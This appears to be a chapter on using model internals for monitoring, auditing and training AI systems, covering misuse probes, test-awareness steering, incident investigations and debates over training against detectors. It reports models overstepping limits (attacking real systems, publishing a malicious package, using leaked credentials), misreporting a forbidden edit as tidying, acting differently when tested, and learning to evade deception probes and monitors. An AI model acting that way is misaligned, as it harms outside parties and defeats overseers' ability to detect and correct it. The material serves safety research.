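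6. Study the mechanism when two explanations would call for different fixes, or when a failure would be serious and you cannot test the conditions in which it might occur. Before relying on an explanation, use it to predict the result of an experiment you have not yet run.

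## Monitoring and investigating models in use

AI developers use the internals of their models to catch misuse, to audit models before release and to investigate failures. A misuse alarm only has to predict which conversations are harmful. Audits and investigations need causal evidence, because an audit has to show how a model would act in conditions that the auditors cannot fully recreate, and an investigation has to show what caused an action.

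### Probes as alarms

To stop people from using a model to plan attacks, a developer can have a second language model read every conversation, but this may double the computation required. A probe needs far less computation because it reuses activations the first model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

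Their probe, built at Anthropic, looks for dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has to score every token while the model is still writing, but each training label covers a whole exchange. An answer that ends in dangerous instructions may begin harmlessly, and if every token counted equally, training would teach the probe to treat such beginnings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger the alarm, and weight the training error at each position by

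weight_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

Here z̄_t is the averaged score at token t. If there are only two tokens, one in the harmless opening that scores −3 and one in the instructions that scores 3, their weights are 0.0025 and 0.9975, so the opening hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, the formula gives most weight to the highest scores, which would cause a false alarm.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information from a model. Attacks succeeded about 1.4 percent of the time against a probe that read all layers, and more often against probes that read fewer. The full probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

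Someone still has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on validation data:

error = Σ_i w_i e_i / Σ_i w_i

Here e_i is the error rate on one kind of prompt. The weight w_i is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. One more false alarm per 100 ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten more missed attacks per 100 attacks. This weighting makes sense because ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks.

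### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90 percent of the harmful conversations and 1 percent of the harmless ones. A second check with the same error rates then examines every conversation the probe flagged.

| Per million conversations | Harmful | Harmless | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | |
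| After the probe | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Only about 0.9 percent of the probe's alarms are correct, so a developer who blocked every flagged conversation would mostly block innocent users. The second check must be about 111 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one for half of the final alarms to be correct, and 1,000 times as likely for nine in ten to be correct. To meet the higher standard, a check that catches 90 percent of the harmful conversations passed to it could wrongly flag at most 0.09 percent of the harmless ones.

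The second stage has to achieve this on the conversations that the probe misclassified, which are harder than average. If both stages mistake chemistry homework for weapons research, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than their probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

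The second check cannot recover a conversation that the probe missed, so it makes sense to set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms. In Anthropic's system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the final score is

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, as in the example, at most a fifth of these refusals would be correct, but the mistaken ones would affect only about four exchanges in 10,000.

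The table compares this system with three that used no probe. It shows computation relative to the oldest system. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Computation | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
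| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker, because even at the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed only 1.7 weaknesses on average. The testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a single attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

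### Long prompts and disguised requests

A probe can serve as an alarm even if no one knows why its score predicts harm. If it relies on an accidental feature of the wording, it is still useful as long as harmful requests have that feature. But users write many kinds of prompts, and attackers can change their wording on purpose, so a probe that does well on familiar data may fail in use.

A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt can miss a harmful request if the prompt is long. Suppose a harmful request of 10 tokens, each scoring 5, sits among 9,990 tokens of program code that each score −1. The average is −0.99, so the probe does not flag the prompt. Taking the highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens gives 5 and catches the request. However, a long prompt contains many groups of 10 tokens, and any of them may score high by chance.

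Kramár and colleagues found that some probes missed attacks in long prompts, while others flagged too many harmless ones. Their long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the prompt missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of long ones. A probe that added up the highest scores of 20 separate detectors missed no long attacks but flagged 82 percent of the long harmless prompts. They selected a probe that uses learned weights to average within windows of ten tokens, then takes the highest result. It missed 3 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of long harmless prompts, although its training data contained only short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

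Disguised requests were harder to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42 percent of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 21 percent. The probe did better on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4 percent to Flash's 8.7 percent. Combining the two can help because each did better on a different kind of attack. In one version, the probe classifies requests when its score is very high or very low, and Flash classifies the rest. This had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Google has since put probes based on this research into Gemini products, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

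### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, outside testers at Apollo Research could not rule out that the model's deception rates were low partly because it recognised the tests (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's own auditors used steering to investigate this.

The auditors first looked at how the model had changed during training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for AI safety had grown stronger, and they were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. According to the researcher Tim Hua, the auditors then steered against SAE features related to testing, and along directions from contrasting pairs of statements, such as one that the scenario is fictional and one that it is real. The model then mentioned being tested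 much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

As with other steering results, only an increase in misbehavior beyond what random vectors of the same length cause is specific to the features. Even a specific increase does not show how often the ordinary model would misbehave in real use. A feature for suspicious content is also useful outside tests, for example when the model reads a fraudulent email, so suppressing it may remove the model's normal caution and make it behave worse than the ordinary model would. Steering may also leave some recognition of the test in place, so the steered model could behave better than the ordinary one does in real use. This is possible even if the steered model mentions the test less often, because the natural language autoencoders described earlier found signs of test awareness that the model never mentioned.

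The method can be checked on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua used models trained to act differently in evaluations, so the steered model could be compared directly with the unsteered model in real use. Researchers had no such reference for Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour increased when the directions were suppressed, which shows that something in them had been reducing it in those tests. This is a reason to distrust the unsteered scores, but the steered scores are not estimates of real-world rates.

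In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the model also improved on tests that gave it too little context to tell them from real use. He concludes that the model's awareness of being tested had some effect but was not the main reason for the better results.

#### Later models

Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models still treat test awareness as a problem, but a limited one. Upstox quotes the company as finding that Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested had a "moderate effect" on behaviour related to alignment, though Anthropic did not think this prevented it from finding important problems. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic's August *Risk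 Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested does not reveal how it behaves in situations the tests leave out. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during security exercises, Anthropic acknowledged that it had found no warning of misconduct this severe in its audits before release. It had never tested behaviour in a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, while the company was monitoring that use.

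### What a model was thinking when it acted

Investigators examining an incident have a record of what the model did and wrote, but may doubt the reasons it gave. In one case, Mythos Preview inserted code that gave it permission to edit a forbidden file, then removed the code and described this as innocent tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and that a verbal description of the activations called the action a "cleanup to avoid detection". These readings are good reason to doubt the model's account. But to show that the internal state behind them led to the cleanup, researchers would have to suppress that state and see whether the model left the code in place.

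The most detailed use of internal evidence so far is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It covers four incidents in which models had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database.

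Mythos 5 wrote throughout that the internet it had reached was simulated. In July, Anthropic reported that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed this. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it was too strong.

#### The internal evidence

Anthropic examined the activations with two tools. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, it detected words of doubt, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6 percent of token positions, compared with 8.2 percent in matched sentences. The model expressed no such doubt in the text. The second tool, a natural language autoencoder, produced descriptions indicating that the environment was real for 44 (19 percent) of the 234 actions for which the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation.

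Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The difference between 11.6 and 8.2 percent is small. The autoencoder is known to invent details, so the 19 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often it produces such descriptions when a system really is simulated.

The tools also gave hints of rationalisation. When investigators paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 about its situation, it said in 2,430 answers that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. For 103 of these answers, repeated descriptions referred to something like "building a justification for continuing". But these answers were arguments for continuing, so the descriptions may only have summarised the text.

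A second model, used only for research inside Anthropic, provided a better comparison. It often wrote that it would not attack a real target and then carried on. The investigators found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and in none of the answers where the model treated the target as real and stopped. The contrast is suggestive, but 95 percent of the answers in the first group also showed no stable sign.

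The stronger evidence against Mythos 5's account came from outside the model. The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result it had received from its tools, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgement for only 1 percent of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but something about the longer context changed how it interpreted the results. The internal readings were consistent with this conclusion, but Anthropic could have reached it without them.

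#### Finding the cause of an action

The investigators tested what an action depended on by editing the transcript, running the model again from that point and recording what it did. This works like activation patching, but changes the text instead of the activations. The clearest results came from Claude Opus 4.7, which had mistaken a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name.

| Change to the transcript | Runs with any action against the company |
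|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised did. Opus 4.7 had already called the target real in its reasoning, but assumed that the target was part of the exercise. The experiment supports the view that the attack depended on this assumption.

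By contrast, when Mythos 5 saw stronger signs of a real system just before it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. It still acted outside its assigned environment in about 45 percent of runs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of runs. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain the attack.

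Momentum seems to be part of the explanation. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder of which systems were in scope. When investigators inserted one, it stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent if three of its own turns followed the reminder.

These experiments changed the text, not the activations, so they do not show whether the unspoken doubts had any effect. Steering could test this by strengthening the representation of a real system without adding evidence to the transcript. If this stopped the attacks and random vectors of the same size did not, the representation would at least be able to control the action.

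Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The incident is a reason for caution about that trust. An automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because references to a simulation in the reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. It flagged about 50 percent when the reasoning was removed.

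Anthropic also ran the misuse classifiers from its released models on the three main transcripts, and they flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each. Many of those turns came before the model reached the internet, while it was still doing the exercise as intended. The classifiers would have ended the session, but they detected hacking, not the decision to go beyond the exercise. A classifier can therefore be right about when to stop a model without helping to explain what the model did.

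#### Looking for the cause in training

Editing a transcript shows only what a finished model responds to, so finding out why Mythos 5 came to reason this way requires another kind of experiment. Anthropic searched the training records and found milder examples of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed. These examples did not become more common during training, so training did not seem to be consistently rewarding them.

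The investigators then compared the released Mythos 5 with a model that had branched off from the same partly trained version and received more training on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. These included impossible tasks in which only accepting failure was rewarded. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the shared starting point scored about 5.2 on average, the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1 and the model with the extra training scored 2.8. This is causal evidence that such training reduces the bias, but it does not show where the bias came from. Anthropic reports that it found no single root cause.

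A separate incident led to a similar dispute about causes. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. UK AISI found that in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the challenge in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that the situation is simulated.

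Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains this. The steering that auditors used on Sonnet 4.5 could help settle the question. If suppressing the newer models' features for test awareness made attacks common again, and steering with random vectors did not, test awareness would be the more likely explanation, provided that the suppression had not also removed the models' ordinary caution.

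## Using internal signals in training

A probe can detect deception in a model even when the model's written reasoning looks honest. A developer may also want to train the model on the probe, for example by rewarding replies that the probe scores as honest. This may make the model more honest, but the model may instead learn only to get good scores, which leaves the developer with a dishonest model and a probe that no longer detects the dishonesty. Control then conflicts with explanation, because the attempt to change the model can destroy the evidence of whether it changed.

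### The held-out-test argument

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) uses invented numbers to explain why a developer might keep a test out of training. In the example, only 10 percent of training runs produce an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass, so a developer who discards every model that fails ends up with an aligned model half the time.

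Now suppose the developer makes passing the test part of the training objective. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass while remaining misaligned. Training makes that change, so all 1,000 models pass, and passing is no evidence that a model is aligned. The last row of the table shows a more hopeful case, in which training on the test makes half of the misaligned models aligned.

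| Use of the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back until the end | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Part of training, models only learn to pass | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Part of training, half of the misaligned models improve | 550 | 450 | 55% |

The 50 percent follows from the assumptions, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10 percent is a guess about what training will do. In the hopeful case, training on the test gives slightly better odds than holding it back. But the developer cannot know which case applies, because all 1,000 models pass the test in both cases.

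Holding the test back from training has drawbacks too. Only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so a developer needs five or six complete training runs on average to get a model that passes. The runs are also similar, so if one fails, the next may well fail for the same reason. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of alignment, and that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing.

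Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Taufeeque and colleagues have since confirmed the danger experimentally in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which found that models trained against a deception detector can learn to pass the detector without changing their behavior.

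### How much pressure each method puts on the signal

Using a probe to choose training data puts the least pressure on the probe. The developer scores texts before training begins and keeps those that score well, so the model cannot search for new texts with high scores. The model can still learn from any bad texts that the probe let through.

Steering or ablating a concept during fine-tuning changes the model's activations as it learns. This doesn't reward the model for improving a score computed from those activations, but the model may learn to use directions that the intervention doesn't affect.

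Using a probe score as the reward in reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the probe. In the standard methods, each reply y contributes an update proportional to

R(y) · ∇ log p(y)

Here R(y) is the reward and p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the reply. Taufeeque and colleagues prove that, because the reward only multiplies the gradient, the update contains no information about how to change the activations to get a better score. The model can still happen to produce replies that score well for the wrong reason, and training will then reinforce them.

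Passing gradients through the probe puts the most pressure on it. The developer adds λp to the training loss, where p is the probe's estimate that something bad is present. For a linear probe with weight vector w, the gradient of this penalty with respect to the activation is

λ p (1 − p) w

Each training step can thus push the activation directly against w, which lowers the score whether or not the behaviour changes.

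Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both the weakest and the strongest kind of pressure on Gemma-3-1B. In the first experiment, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, a probe picked the best and the worst, and they trained the model to prefer the best. For comparison, they also used an ordinary text classifier in place of the probe. Before training, 23 percent of replies were toxic. The table shows the results, including the AUROC of probes not used in training and of new probes trained afterwards.

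| What picked the replies | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the second experiment, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and passed gradients through a probe to limit how toxic it became. The share of toxic replies rose to 35 percent, compared with 38 percent without the probe. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but new ones worked well.

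These results come from one small model and one random seed, and the two experiments used different training data, so they don't show how much worse the stronger pressure is. Surprisingly, training with the text classifier harmed probe accuracy the most, even though it never involved a probe. Keeping a probe out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will still work afterwards.

Even an accurate probe can be a bad reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a probe that recognised correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles almost perfectly. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

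### Features as rewards

Goodfire has had more success using probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Training a model to be accurate is expensive because it requires checking each claim, usually by searching the web. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims that Gemma-3-12B made in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts.

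The system has four probes. One finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. If that probability is high enough, the program asks the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct the claim. The other two probes supply the reward, one for retractions and one for corrections:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scores legibility and relevance from the text. If all three scores run from 0 to 1, a clear correction might earn 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.72. Gibberish with a probe score of 0.95 might earn 0.1 × 1 × 0.95, or about 0.1.

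The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent, but most of the reduction depends on running the probes while the model writes. The trained model on its own hallucinated only 10 percent less. Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later errors less likely. The remaining 13 points came from the repaired claims themselves. The model wrote 32 possible repairs for each suspect claim, and the reward probes helped to choose one. The original Gemma hallucinated roughly 31 percent less with the same monitoring and insertions but no reinforcement learning, so about half of the 58 percent reduction did not require training on the probes.

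The cost saving is clearer. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Using the probes to choose among repairs also worked better than asking Gemma to grade them in words, by nearly 15 percentage points when there were 256 to choose from. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, suggests that Gemma may not use the information the probes read because its earlier training rewarded fluent, confident answers, or because it checks facts in a part of the network that has little influence on what it writes.

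#### Keeping the probes valid

During training, the program fed the new model's text to a frozen copy of the original Gemma and ran the reward probes on the copy's activations. The new model could therefore earn a reward only by changing its text, not by changing its own activations. Prasad and colleagues also used simple probes, which have less capacity to learn accidental patterns. The scores for legibility and relevance discouraged unnatural text.

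After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the new model's own activations and used them to choose among 32 repairs. The shares of claims corrected and retracted were essentially the same as when the probes ran on the frozen copy, though they tested only one random seed. This is good evidence that the probes still worked after this amount of training, but the researchers accept that more training might change the result.

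A frozen copy cannot prevent the model from learning to write text that misleads the probes. The main check against this is Gemini, which judged the final answers using web searches. But Gemini had also labelled the data for the probes, so a consistent mistake could affect both the rewards and the evaluation. The researchers audited samples by hand to look for such mistakes. They also ruled out that the model had simply become more evasive, since it still made about 63 claims per answer. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on other benchmarks barely changed.

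Hallucination may be an unusually favourable case for training with internal signals. Honest behaviour that earns a high reward is easy to find, because a model can give the facts it has learned and otherwise answer "I don't know". Such behaviour might be much harder to find in a task where cheating is the simplest way to succeed.

### Changing activations during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Two methods from 2025 are meant to prevent this by changing the model's activations during training.

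*Preventative steering*, from the researchers who introduced persona vectors, adds a vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the model then does not need to move in that direction to fit the data. Suppose the examples are easiest to fit when the activation has a value of 5 along an "evil" direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they produce that value. If the vector already supplies it, the weights can stay as they are, and the value returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector.

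Casademunt and colleagues proposed *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which instead removes the unwanted concept from the activations. It projects the activations away from the concept's directions in both the forward and backward passes. A model could fit the sports examples by becoming reckless about sports or by becoming malicious in general. If CAFT removes the directions for general malice, the model has to fit the examples by becoming reckless about sports.

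Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Inoculation Adapters* on nine tasks that each mixed a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one task, they translated the reckless sports advice into French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, preventative steering offered a better trade-off than CAFT between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The paper's own method trains a small LoRA module to show the unwanted trait, attaches it during the main training, then discards it. One version of this method kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more strongly. The results varied a lot between tasks, and the error bars on the averages are too wide to show how large the advantage is.

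The comparison also included inoculation prompting, a simpler method that needs no access to activations. The developer instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training and leaves the instruction out afterwards. This method was competitive with preventative steering overall, but it did badly on three tasks where the model could not follow the instruction or refused to, such as one where a safety-trained model was told to produce hate speech. Preventative steering worked on two of these tasks, and the adapters worked on all three.

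#### When the data push back

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, put stronger pressure on the internals. They looked for SAE features that could cause misalignment in a healthy model when strengthened and reduce it in a misaligned one when weakened. During fine-tuning they penalised any increase in these features:

penalty = λ Σ_k max(0, z_k − z_k,base)²

Here z_k is the feature's strength in the model being trained and z_k,base is its strength in a frozen copy of the original. If a feature's strength is 1 in the original, raising it to 3 adds a penalty of 4λ, and lowering it to 0.5 adds none. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies to decreases instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six kinds of bad training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task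 fell by about 4 percent.

With prolonged training, however, the misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had started to use other features or layers. If so, the penalised features could look normal in a misbehaving model, which would have made them useless as a test for misalignment.

In Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, concludes from such failures that training methods should not fight gradient descent. If the training data require a concept and one representation of it is blocked, the model will eventually find another. Preventative steering follows this principle because it supplies the unwanted direction instead of blocking it. CAFT blocks a direction, but it can still work if the data leave the model another good solution.

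### The debate in 2026

McGrath's essay also proposed a much larger role for interpretability in training. If a model learns from text in which someone solves a maths problem while talking like a pirate, it picks up both the maths and the pirate talk. McGrath wants to use tools such as SAEs to show what each example would teach, so that developers can keep the maths and reject the rest. Many people concerned with AI safety objected that this was the forbidden technique.

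*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, defends this research, but not yet its use in the most advanced models. Some goals are easier to specify through internals than through behaviour, such as having a model behave well for reasons other than knowing it is being watched. All training optimises a model against an imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle why that should be acceptable for outputs but not for internals. Experiments are needed to find out how quickly each tool for reading internals becomes unreliable when used in training.

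Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to be worth reserving as a test. Anthropic's later investigation of Mythos 5 somewhat supports this, since the internal readings were inconclusive. But such readings may become more valuable as models put less of their reasoning into words, and if developers have already trained on them, they may no longer work as a test when developers need one.

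The best reply to Nanda is that a developer who trains on a model's internals may have nothing further to check. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes Bronson Schoen, who points out that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the internals. Internals therefore differ from outputs in this respect, even if both are imperfect measures. Nanda answers that there is more than one way to check internals, and that activation oracles might still work after a linear probe has failed.

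#### Commercial pressure

Some critics object less to the research than to what companies will do with it. One commenter on Nanda's essay suspected that Goodfire planned to sell the leading AI companies help with training on internals. Schoen expects companies to adopt any technique that makes their models more useful unless someone has already shown that it teaches concealment. This puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because concealment would by its nature be hard to detect.

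Nanda thought this plan unlikely because there are only about five potential customers, and each could develop the technique itself. Nanda also expected the leading companies to avoid the complication unless the gains were large, although another commenter estimated the necessary changes would take a few days.

Goodfire has since begun to sell this kind of training. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), the company announced a private test version of a training platform in July and used the platform to reproduce its hallucination work. Goodfire also advertises the 58 percent reduction on *Large Language Models*, a page for customers. This confirms the commercial interest but is not evidence that any leading company trains its main models this way.

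#### Conditional defences

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that developers may train on internals if they keep other measures for testing that don't fail in the same situations as the ones used in training. It also argues that training on probes is better than training on written reasoning, because developers can hold back probes from other layers and training on probes doesn't take away anything people could read for themselves. Its main evidence comes from Taufeeque and colleagues, who found that training could produce honest models if the penalty was large enough and a second penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. These models solved as many coding tasks as models with no incentive to cheat.

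How often a model lies after training also depends on how many lies the detector catches. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which models lied in under 25 percent of cases after training with a detector that caught more than about 80 percent of lies. With a detector that caught fewer than about 70 percent, they lied in over 85 percent of cases. A developer therefore needs to know what share of lies a detector misses before using it as a reward.

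Byrnes accepts the case against simple versions of the technique in language models but defends a different design. A person can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to internal states. Byrnes argues that this does not ruin the signal because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, and the reward does not directly alter the beliefs it depends on. Language models lack this separation. Byrnes later added that even with this separation, rewards could reinforce a deceptive plan that happened not to trigger the detector.

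### Measurements that would decide

Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, such as probes for training and activation oracles for testing. Whether this works depends on how much training on the first set also reduces the accuracy of the second. Suppose training on a probe leaves 400 aligned and 600 misaligned models, all of which pass that probe. If a second test is still 90 percent accurate, 360 of the aligned models and 60 of the misaligned ones pass it, so 86 percent of the models that pass are aligned. If the training also causes half of the misaligned models to pass the second test, 360 aligned and 300 misaligned models pass, and the share falls to 55 percent.

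Researchers can measure this spread by training one model with a probe in the reward and another on the same task without it, then comparing how well other detectors work on each model, including probes trained on different layers and data. The second model is necessary because ordinary training also changes what probes can detect. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on coding tasks in which cheating earned reward, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even without a probe in the reward. Adding a probe did not increase the change in activations.

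A new probe trained on labelled examples of the cheating still detected it perfectly. But a developer looking for hidden misconduct doesn't know which answers are dishonest, so can't label them. A more relevant measure is how well a detector built beforehand works on misconduct that researchers have confirmed in some other way. Researchers can measure this only if some misconduct remains, because they can't test whether a detector still catches lies on a model that has become entirely honest.

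The training should continue well past the point where the results look good, since BLOCK-EM failed only as training went on. Researchers should also test the effect of repeatedly retraining the probe during training. Nanda expects this to do the most damage, because it rewards the model for being hard for any probe to read. Taufeeque and colleagues found that retraining made little difference to honesty, but that does not show whether later probes would still work.

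If the held-back detectors remain as accurate as in the comparison model and independent checks show that the model behaves better, Nanda and Goodfire have the stronger case. If the detectors lose more accuracy than in the comparison model, the critics are right to worry even if behavior improved, because any remaining misbehavior would be harder to find.
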